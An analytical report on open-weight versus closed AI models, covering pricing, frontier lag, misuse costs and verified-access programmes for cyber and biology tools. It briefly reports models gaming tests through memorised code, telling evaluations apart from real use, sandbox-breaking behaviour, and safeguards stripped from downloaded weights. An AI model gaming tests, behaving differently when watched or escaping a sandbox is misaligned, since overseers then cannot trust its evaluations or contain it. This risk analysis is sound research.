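An open rival gives every user of a closed model an alternative. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a research summary from the Toulouse School of Economics, users who get little value from AI move to the open model, and those who get the most stay with the seller. The seller does best to cut prices for the users in between.

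| Per month | Light user | Middle user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the closed plan | $25 | $100 | $600 |
| Price of the closed plan | $20 | $60 | $200 |
| Net gain from the closed plan | $5 | $40 | $400 |
| Net gain from the open model | $10 | $45 | $250 |
| Seller's cost of serving the user | $16 | $30 | $100 |

The seller would have to charge the light user less than $15 to keep him, which is below its cost of $16, so it does not try to keep him. It can keep the middle user at a profit by cutting his price from $60 to just under $55. The heavy user still pays the old price, though his bill might also fall if the cheaper middle plan became good enough to tempt him.

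The evidence on price cuts is mixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) claims that each major open release leads to measurable price cuts by closed rivals, but Demirer and colleagues found that closed models rarely change price. Both could be right if closed sellers respond mainly by launching cheaper models, which would let them compete for mid-market customers without cutting the price of their best model. Some US developers have also published open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma.

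A large company could also sell below cost to drive out competitors and raise prices later. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) discussed this danger before there were many strong open models. Published weights make this strategy less attractive because they remain available, so a host that gives up during the price war can rent machines and return when prices rise.

### The release of Kimi K3

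In January 2025 investors reacted strongly to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model that cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's comparable o1-preview cost $60. On 16 July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 and planned to publish its 2.8 trillion weights. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much closer in price to its closed rivals than R1 had been.

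| | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (closed) | $6 | $640 |

K3's tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but it used so many of them that the full set of tests cost only 29% less. It was also the slowest of these models. Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored slightly lower, cost about a quarter as much as K3 to test. An open model is therefore not always the cheapest choice, and competition among hosts can't offset the cost of a model that needs a lot of computing. K3 has about seven times as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, so fewer companies can afford the machines to serve it.

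Taboga compares how share prices moved around the two releases. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 1.5% both times, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia lost 17.0% after R1 and 4.6% after K3. Two other Chinese AI developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%), had the largest losses after K3. Futures linked to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet listed, fell 5.0% and 1.8%.

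Taboga argues that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, whereas they saw K3 as another capable supplier. The companies most at risk from K3 were those that sold similar models and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the top-scoring open model until K3's release. Its customers had already chosen an open model, so they were probably the easiest to win over. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have other large businesses, lost only about 1%.

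This fits the account of why closed sellers keep customers, but it is weak evidence. In the days around K3's release, companies also reported earnings, chip shares fell more broadly, and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate the effects of these events and treats the figures only as description.

The companies' own decisions are more informative. Within days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Anthropic soon released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the index. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, but didn't cut prices at the top of its range. Bergemann and colleagues' model predicts this pattern. But more efficient systems may also explain the cut, and K3 wasn't the only new competitor. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The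 Worst Moment* notes that Meta and SpaceX, the owner of Grok, had also just released models that undercut Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

### Who pays for training

If hosts charge only what it costs to run a model, they have nothing left to pay the developer that trained it. Developers could require a fee in their licences, but many don't. The Manhattan Institute found that 81% of larger Chinese open models, compared with 29% of American ones, carried Apache or MIT licences, which let a host sell access to the model without paying the developer.

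Some developers make their money on other products. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models hoping that more use of AI will sell more chips. If a model costs $100 million and Nvidia keeps half of each extra sale as profit, it has to sell $200 million more in chips to break even, which is about 0.25% of its revenue in one quarter. Cloud companies can also gain when customers rent their machines to run a free model. The investor Gavin Baker similarly argued in Big Technology in July 2026 that lower margins on models are good for every other part of the industry.

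Moonshot relies more on selling access to its own model. It can charge more than other hosts to customers who want the developer's own service, and no other host can offer the model until Moonshot publishes the weights. Its annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, and it was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of about $30 billion. Investors paying that price expect the profits to come much later.

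Chinese national and local authorities cover some of the remaining costs by investing in AI companies through state-guided funds, building computing centres and giving companies vouchers for computing and data. The Manhattan Institute thinks these subsidies help explain China's strength in open models. Taboga agrees that state support can speed up a developer's growth but warns against assuming that any particular low price comes from a subsidy, since good engineering can also lower prices.

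Good engineering also reduces the money needed to train a model. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for the base model behind R1, excluding earlier research, and $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that followed. Later analyses questioned its claims about its costs. A developer may save more by distilling a rival's model, in which case the rival has unwillingly paid for part of the training.

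None of these sources of money is guaranteed. A chipmaker may decide it no longer needs to give models away, investors may want profits, and a government may want to keep its best models at home.

### If developers stopped publishing

If developers stopped releasing open weights, the weights already in circulation would remain available. Hosts would still compete to serve them, and better chips would keep making them cheaper to run. A customer satisfied with today's open models would notice little at first. Anyone who wanted a newer capability would have to buy it from a seller of closed models, and the old open models would put less pressure on that seller's prices each year.

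As a rough guide to the immediate cost, Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open models would lose $350 million to $1.23 billion in value a year if they moved to closed alternatives. This is small compared with the $24.8 billion because few people used open models in 2025. The loss would be much larger at the usage levels of July 2026. The estimate also leaves out the effect on users of closed models, whose sellers would have less reason to cut prices.

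Competition between closed sellers can also push prices down, as Grok 4.5 was cheaper than K3 although it was closed. Without open weights, then, prices would not necessarily rise to the level of today's most expensive closed models. But this competition is less dependable, because a few companies can all decide to raise prices or stop serving a group of customers. With open weights, a new host can enter the market without anyone's permission.

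### What cheaper use means for misuse

Competition among hosts makes tokens cheaper for everyone, including criminals. Extortionists can change models more easily than companies can, and they don't need legal recourse against a supplier or certification to satisfy a regulator. They are therefore likely to switch to a cheap open model sooner than a bank would, if it is good enough for the attack. Average market shares do not show this difference. Extortionists who switch may still miss the closed seller's tools for running long tasks, which reduce the time and skill needed.

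A low price does not make a model more capable. The 90% gap, like the main price series, comes from general tests and may not hold for network intrusions or work on pathogens.

A criminal whose account is closed by one host can use the same model through another, and some popular models have more than 20 hosts. To stop him, nearly all of those hosts would have to refuse him, and he could still try to run the weights himself.

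Competition may discourage hosts from checking their customers, because a host that pays for monitoring has higher costs than one that doesn't. The elasticity estimate suggests that if monitoring added 5% to a host's price, the host would lose only about 5% of its sales in the short run. A rule requiring monitoring would remove this disadvantage among the hosts it covered, though customers could still move to a host abroad.

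A ban on new open releases could keep the next dangerous capability under the control of companies that can refuse customers, but it would not raise the price of capabilities already available in published weights.

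## What it takes to use a downloaded model for harm

Someone who has downloaded a model can use it without its developer's permission, but they need a machine that can run it and enough skill to turn its answers into a working attack or weapon. They may also have to wait for a capable enough model, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months.

### What publication removes from the full cost

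A user who runs downloaded weights avoids the account checks, monitoring and filters that come with a hosted model, and the provider can't cut off access. Most models are also trained to refuse certain requests, but people who hold the weights can remove these safeguards.

Several leading open models have had few safeguards to remove. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that safeguards hardly interfered with the institute's tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.3 later refused none of the thirteen simulated attacks that the security company Irregular gave it to carry out, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting when British and American government testers examined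 it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The extortionist from the earlier example could avoid the developer's check by switching to a substitute whose full cost is $900. If the substitute is an open model, the $900 might break down as follows.

| | Hosted model with a check | Open model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or machine rental | $200 | $300 |
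| Time | $100 | $200 |
| Hired help | $0 | $200 |
| Getting past the check | $3,000 | $0 |
| Expected penalty | $2,000 | $200 |
| **Full cost** | **$5,300** | **$900** |

An attacker who uses a downloaded model needs more computing, time and help, but these burdens are small compared with the check and the risk of getting caught. That risk falls from 5% to 0.5% because no developer sees his requests. The remaining risk is that the police can still trace the attack or the ransom payment.

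Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that closed models can have the same weakness. Some developers let customers retrain a hosted model, and researchers have used such a service to undo safeguards. But the developer can shut the service down once it learns of the problem.

### A release cannot be taken back

AISI describes the risk from publishing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible. A developer that finds a dangerous ability a month after an open release can publish a safer version, but people who want the ability will keep the old version.

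The developer therefore has to rely on tests it ran before the release, and these are becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Zhang cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Even after extensive work, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic sells Opus 4.6 only as a hosted model, so it can still add safeguards if the model turns out to be capable of this.

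People may be able to do more with a published model over time, even though the weights in the file stay the same. They can connect it to better software, run it for longer on cheaper machines, or train it further. Publishing a model in 2026 therefore also enables whatever people can do with it in 2028. An old release matters less once newer open models are more capable. The inability to withdraw a release does the most damage when the release makes a dangerous ability available long before another developer would have done so.

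### How large a machine the model needs

To answer at a reasonable speed, a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory of the processors that run it. The space they take up is:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight or, increasingly, 8. Users can round the weights to 4 bits, which makes the file smaller and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

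| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, stored at 4 bits per weight, fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving 20 gigabytes for the text it is processing. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes for its weights alone, which would take 18 such processors. These would cost $540,000 at $30,000 each, not counting servers and electricity. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the computing by using only some of the weights for each token, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

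The largest open models, such as K3, are therefore out of reach for most people who want to run them at home. The investor Tunguz lists another, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, at 2.4 trillion weights. Alibaba previewed it three days after K3's launch.

But a user can rent the machines instead of buying them. If a server with eight of these processors rents for $20 an hour, three servers, which can hold K3, would cost $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day. The cloud company may ask for identification and a payment card, but it doesn't normally check what its customers' software is doing.

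Paying a host by the token is simpler still, and the model's size then affects only the price. At Moonshot's own price for K3, 20 million output tokens cost $300. A host could monitor its customers as closely as a closed developer does, but some hosts promise to keep no record of requests. This privacy is an ordinary commercial service, available to criminals as well as honest buyers. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, mentions that people who run private AI tests use such hosts to keep their questions secret.

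A model's size therefore limits who can run it privately much more than it limits who can use it. A group that won't trust a hosting provider has to buy machines or settle for a smaller model, while a less careful group can use a host and start within minutes.

Gomes thinks restrictions on open models could make monitoring worse by pushing users from services that keep some records to foreign hosts and home computers that nobody audits. He points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on ordinary hardware, and to a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that staff in their organisations were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is good evidence about office workers who find a rule inconvenient, but weaker evidence about extortionists, who would look for an unmonitored host whatever the rules for other users.

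### How far open models trail closed ones

Frontier lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open one. Researchers measure it by choosing a test score and comparing the dates when the first closed model and the first open model reached it. For example, DeepSeek R1 matched a score of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after o1-preview came out.

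*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models on Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months.

The number of months that 8 points represent depends on how fast closed models are improving. In Epoch AI's data, the best closed score rose from about 150 in mid-November 2025 to almost 158 in early March 2026, a gain of 8 points in just under four months. At half that pace, 8 points would represent about eight months.

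Each model's score is also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval of 148 to 159. That interval extends from below the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so their ranking is likely more reliable than the intervals suggest.

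Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and finds that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. But private tests can understate an open model's ability if its host runs it badly. The newsletter Interconnects adds that Epoch AI's index relies on simple test set-ups, without the software for long tasks that developers train their models to use.

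AISI directly measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyberattacks. It gave the models 70 short tasks, suited to people ranging from a technically minded beginner to an expert with over ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

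AISI also ran each model ten times on its simulated 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated network also had no defenders. But AISI did little to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its findings are about cyberattacks and can't support a claim about biology.

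| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, models that fit on one gaming card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

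Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the figure for GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the furniture figure. The lag Barry reports is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Barry and AISI used different tests and models, so their results don't show that the gap has widened again.

AISI warned in July that its result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jump it had seen in April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. A partial answer came in September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in open ones being seen as dangerous. Irregular's tests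 partly support their finding. GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Irregular also found a reason for caution about such scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs the testers examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change much easier to spot. It couldn't do this with private code. Closed models also drew on memory, so it's unclear how this affects estimates of how far open models lag behind them.

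The latest measurement for hardware an individual can afford is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions in July 2025, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 the previous December. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

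The measurement is more than a year old, and the leading open models have since become much larger. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers, Osman (2026) predicted that a single gaming graphics card would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. That would bring abilities that closed models had in February 2026 to a desktop around the end of 2027. This is one practitioner's guess, but it shows why the lag behind closed models differs between a user who rents machines and one who must work offline.

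### What skill, time and materials still limit

Money is now a minor obstacle to many cyberattacks. AISI compared the costs of open and closed models on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI based these figures on the developers' list prices but didn't run the open models on the developers' own services, so the true costs may differ.

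Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that a team there had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed a victim to click once. Firefox's makers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs.

Specialists ran this experiment, and they knew what to ask for and how to tell whether the result worked. An extortionist with a working attack tool still has to reach the victim, avoid notice and collect the money. AISI's simulation also covers only part of an attack, since it starts with the attacker already inside the network.

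Zhang divides what an attacker needs into technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can replace much of the first two. It makes the most difference to a group that already has the other four, such as an established criminal gang without a good programmer, and less to a lone beginner who lacks all six.

For biological weapons, physical work is a much larger part of the effort. A model can explain a procedure, but the user still needs equipment, living material and laboratory skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now beat its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, but answering questions about an experiment is a different skill from carrying it out.

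In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

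The most informative result may be that more than nine in ten people in each group failed. They all had access to the knowledge, so something else stopped them, most likely a lack of practical skill and of time to acquire it.

The comparison between the groups is much less certain, because the percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a 9-percentage-point drop in the success rate to a 6-point rise. A 6-point rise would nearly double the success rate, and a trial of this size could easily miss it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

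The result may not hold for the models of 2026. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, 11 points above o3, one of the strongest models when the trial began. Kimi K2.5, an open model, had already scored slightly higher than o3 in January 2026. AISI notes that models are also getting better at giving real-time help with laboratory work, which a novice needs when an experiment is failing. The trial also covered only novices. A trained biologist who lacks one specialised technique might gain much more from a model, or might not need one.

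### What developers can build in before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous the model would be if someone adapted it for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's staff made the model as capable as they could in biology and cyberattack, then tested it. The adapted model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier by much.

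These tests are more realistic than testing a model with its safeguards in place, because they allow for somebody removing the safeguards. Their results still depend on the skill and budget of the people playing the attacker, and on the tools of 2025. They can give a developer reason not to publish a model, but they don't make a published model safer. The margin was also thin in places. Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the top models were within five points of the company's estimate for human experts.

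In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

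A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge from the model but leaves its ability to read and apply a document. It therefore protects best where the information is hard to find, and does little to stop a user who already has the right papers. The models were also small by 2026 standards, about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the missing information from the material that remains. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so fixing a finished model this way would cost most of what it cost to train originally.

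Material on cyberattacks is harder to filter out of training data, because a model trained without information about software flaws would be bad at fixing them. Alibaba and Tencent nevertheless released open models in 2026 with reduced offensive cyber ability. How much protection this gives depends on whether the ability is missing or only suppressed, since people with the weights can restore a suppressed ability. Telling the two apart takes a test like OpenAI's, in which specialists try to restore the ability, because a model could score low on an ordinary cyber test in either case.

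Even if the treatment worked completely, it would affect only the models that received it. An extortionist who finds Alibaba's latest model unhelpful can download GLM-5.3 instead, at no extra cost. Such measures can keep a new release from making matters worse, but they make attacks harder only if the developers of all the best open models adopt them.

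## Access limited to checked users

A developer that keeps its weights private can leave a dangerous ability in the model and choose who can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer the public a version with strong safeguards, and offer customers who pass a check of identity and purpose a version that refuses fewer requests.

Checking users gives a provider information that their requests alone do not. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. A filter based only on the request has to allow it for both kinds of user or block it for both.

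### From hand-picked partners to open applications

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic was far more selective that month with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. Its Project Glasswing began with about 40 organisations according to Axios, or about 50 according to Anthropic.

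Anthropic picked partners whose software many others rely on. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, and predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. No company can select that many customers individually, and since October security teams have been able to apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which previously covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

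OpenAI's programme is now part of Daybreak, its range of security products. In August OpenAI split it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and authorised attacks.

### A customer's path through a programme

The hospital team and the independent researcher from the earlier example would both apply to Anthropic through an online portal. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in early December, an administrator applies for the hospital and gives its legal name, address and registration number. The researcher applies for herself with a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Both describe the work they want to do, which determines the tier they need.

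| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
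| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Higher tiers require more proof. If the hospital wants Red Team Access for its own testers, it must show that it has an established security programme, for example with a current audit certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that its testers are competent and attest that it carries out background checks. An attestation is only a promise, but Anthropic uses software to enforce some of its other conditions, keeping access switched off until the account's settings comply. Anthropic and the US government review every Specialized Access application together.

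Approved customers may use the model for work on their own systems and for bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and it can't yet sell a product in which clients write their own prompts. Anthropic forbids customers in every tier from using the model for extortion or the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic continues to monitor users after approving them. It keeps requests and answers for 30 days by default, with exemptions for some organisations, and looks for patterns of misuse across many requests. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the process with the rules under which banks identify each customer, learn that customer's normal activity and watch risky customers more closely. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies,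 it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. The only remedy it lists is for refused applicants, who can apply again after seven days.

OpenAI's biology programme leaves more of the policing to the customer. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have a research purpose that fits its mission, a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours and cover third parties' claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Approved organisations use OpenAI's mainline models for biological work and must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which is more capable in biology.

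### One model in two versions

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public, and offered Mythos 5 to approved partners. A separate program, called a classifier, screens requests to Fable, and a less capable model answers those that look like high-risk security work or professional biology. For Fable 5.2, released in November, the substitute is Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity and Opus 5 in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with less strict safeguards.

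Outside the blocked fields, ordinary users lose little. On a test of scientific work with software tools, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. People whose legitimate work resembles an attack lose more. Anthropic admitted at the launch of Fable 5 that its deliberately cautious classifier would divert some of these users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. This is possible if most of the earlier blocks were mistakes, but the number of blocks doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

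OpenAI can relax both the filters that screen requests to a model and the training that makes the model itself refuse. Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how many advanced requests, such as bypassing a log-in or linking several flaws into one attack, each combination of model and filters would carry out.

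| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Admission to Blue made almost no difference for these tasks. OpenAI chose the requests because they were advanced, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday defensive work, but they do show that a person can pass a check and still not get the capability.

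OpenAI has also restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls critical for cyberattack. Daybreak customers got Astra first, in September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A broader release followed. At the end of November, OpenAI reduced Astra's refusals only for organisations with Red approval. Everyone else, including individuals in Blue, had the standard safeguards. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had similar limits, and a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber required another approval.

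### Rationing by eligibility

When buyers want more than a seller will supply, the seller can ration by price, raising it until enough buyers drop out, which favours whoever can pay the most. Rationing by eligibility instead keeps the price down and serves only buyers who qualify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both versions, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, although anyone can buy Fable and only approved customers can buy Mythos. OpenAI likewise warns that no purchase or contract guarantees admission to Daybreak.

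Price alone would be a poor way to keep out attackers, because an extortionist who expects a large ransom can outbid a volunteer who maintains free software. An eligibility check that works would admit the volunteer and exclude the extortionist, but qualifying can be expensive. Large companies often already have audit certificates, managed devices and background checks, while a small applicant may have to pay for them. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos before the company had a formal application process, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

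Limiting access to checked users also makes resale profitable. In the earlier example, the extortionist paid $3,000 for a verified account and used only $200 worth of tokens. An insider at an approved company could make that $3,000 by selling an account. Resale would be less profitable if the provider rationed access by price, because the official price would already be close to what the keenest buyers would pay.

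Both developers subsidise some of the users they admit. OpenAI promised $10 million in API credits in February, and *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) lists the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits with Project Glasswing. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a $35 million credit fund for open-source software that the company set up in August.

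If scanning one software project takes 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens, the scan costs $1,200 at the list price of Mythos 5.2, and $35 million would pay for about 29,000 scans. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and repairing the flaws that scans find, and a volunteer maintainer needs time more than tokens for that work.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get Defense Access from Anthropic or Blue from OpenAI. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier above, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions. These researchers therefore have no regular way to use the least restricted models to develop exploits, which are working attacks that prove how serious a flaw is.

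Small testing firms have a somewhat better chance of getting access. One recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability can be enough evidence for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A firm with neither such a credit nor a recognised accreditation or membership needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. A new one-person firm with no published discovery would meet none of these requirements.

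When the developers chose partners by hand, they could easily overlook volunteer maintainers. The first participants OpenAI named in April included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Maintainers can now apply to Anthropic as individuals, so their main obstacles are probably the paid subscription and the time needed to deal with what the model finds.

Cyber defenders outside the US depend partly on US government decisions for access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access in June. But after a US export order interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations. Biologists face different barriers. OpenAI's biology programme requires an institutional affiliation, and Fable blocks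 most biology research.

Anthropic tries to reach more defenders by giving them the model's results instead of the model. Companies with an Enterprise plan can use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos, even if they haven't joined the verification programme. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic argues that this is much less risky than direct access, which seems right. However, a repair can still reveal the flaw, as it did in the Firefox experiment, and a customer could submit a copy of someone else's open-source code.

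### What a check can achieve

Suppose 20,000 people apply to a programme and 20 of them are malicious. The programme's check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the legitimate ones. It therefore admits 1 malicious applicant and 17,982 legitimate ones, and refuses 19 malicious applicants and 1,998 legitimate ones. More than 99% of the people it refuses are legitimate, because so few applicants are malicious.

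| | Malicious applicants | Share of them stopped | Legitimate applicants refused | Attackers admitted | Legitimate users turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 95% | 10% | 1 | 1,998 |
| Looser check | 20 | 80% | 2% | 4 | 400 |
| Stricter check | 20 | 99% | 30% | 0.2 | 5,994 |
| Better forgeries | 20 | 50% | 10% | 10 | 1,998 |
| More attackers | 200 | 95% | 10% | 10 | 1,980 |

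(The 0.2 is an average, so one attacker would get through in about five such rounds.)

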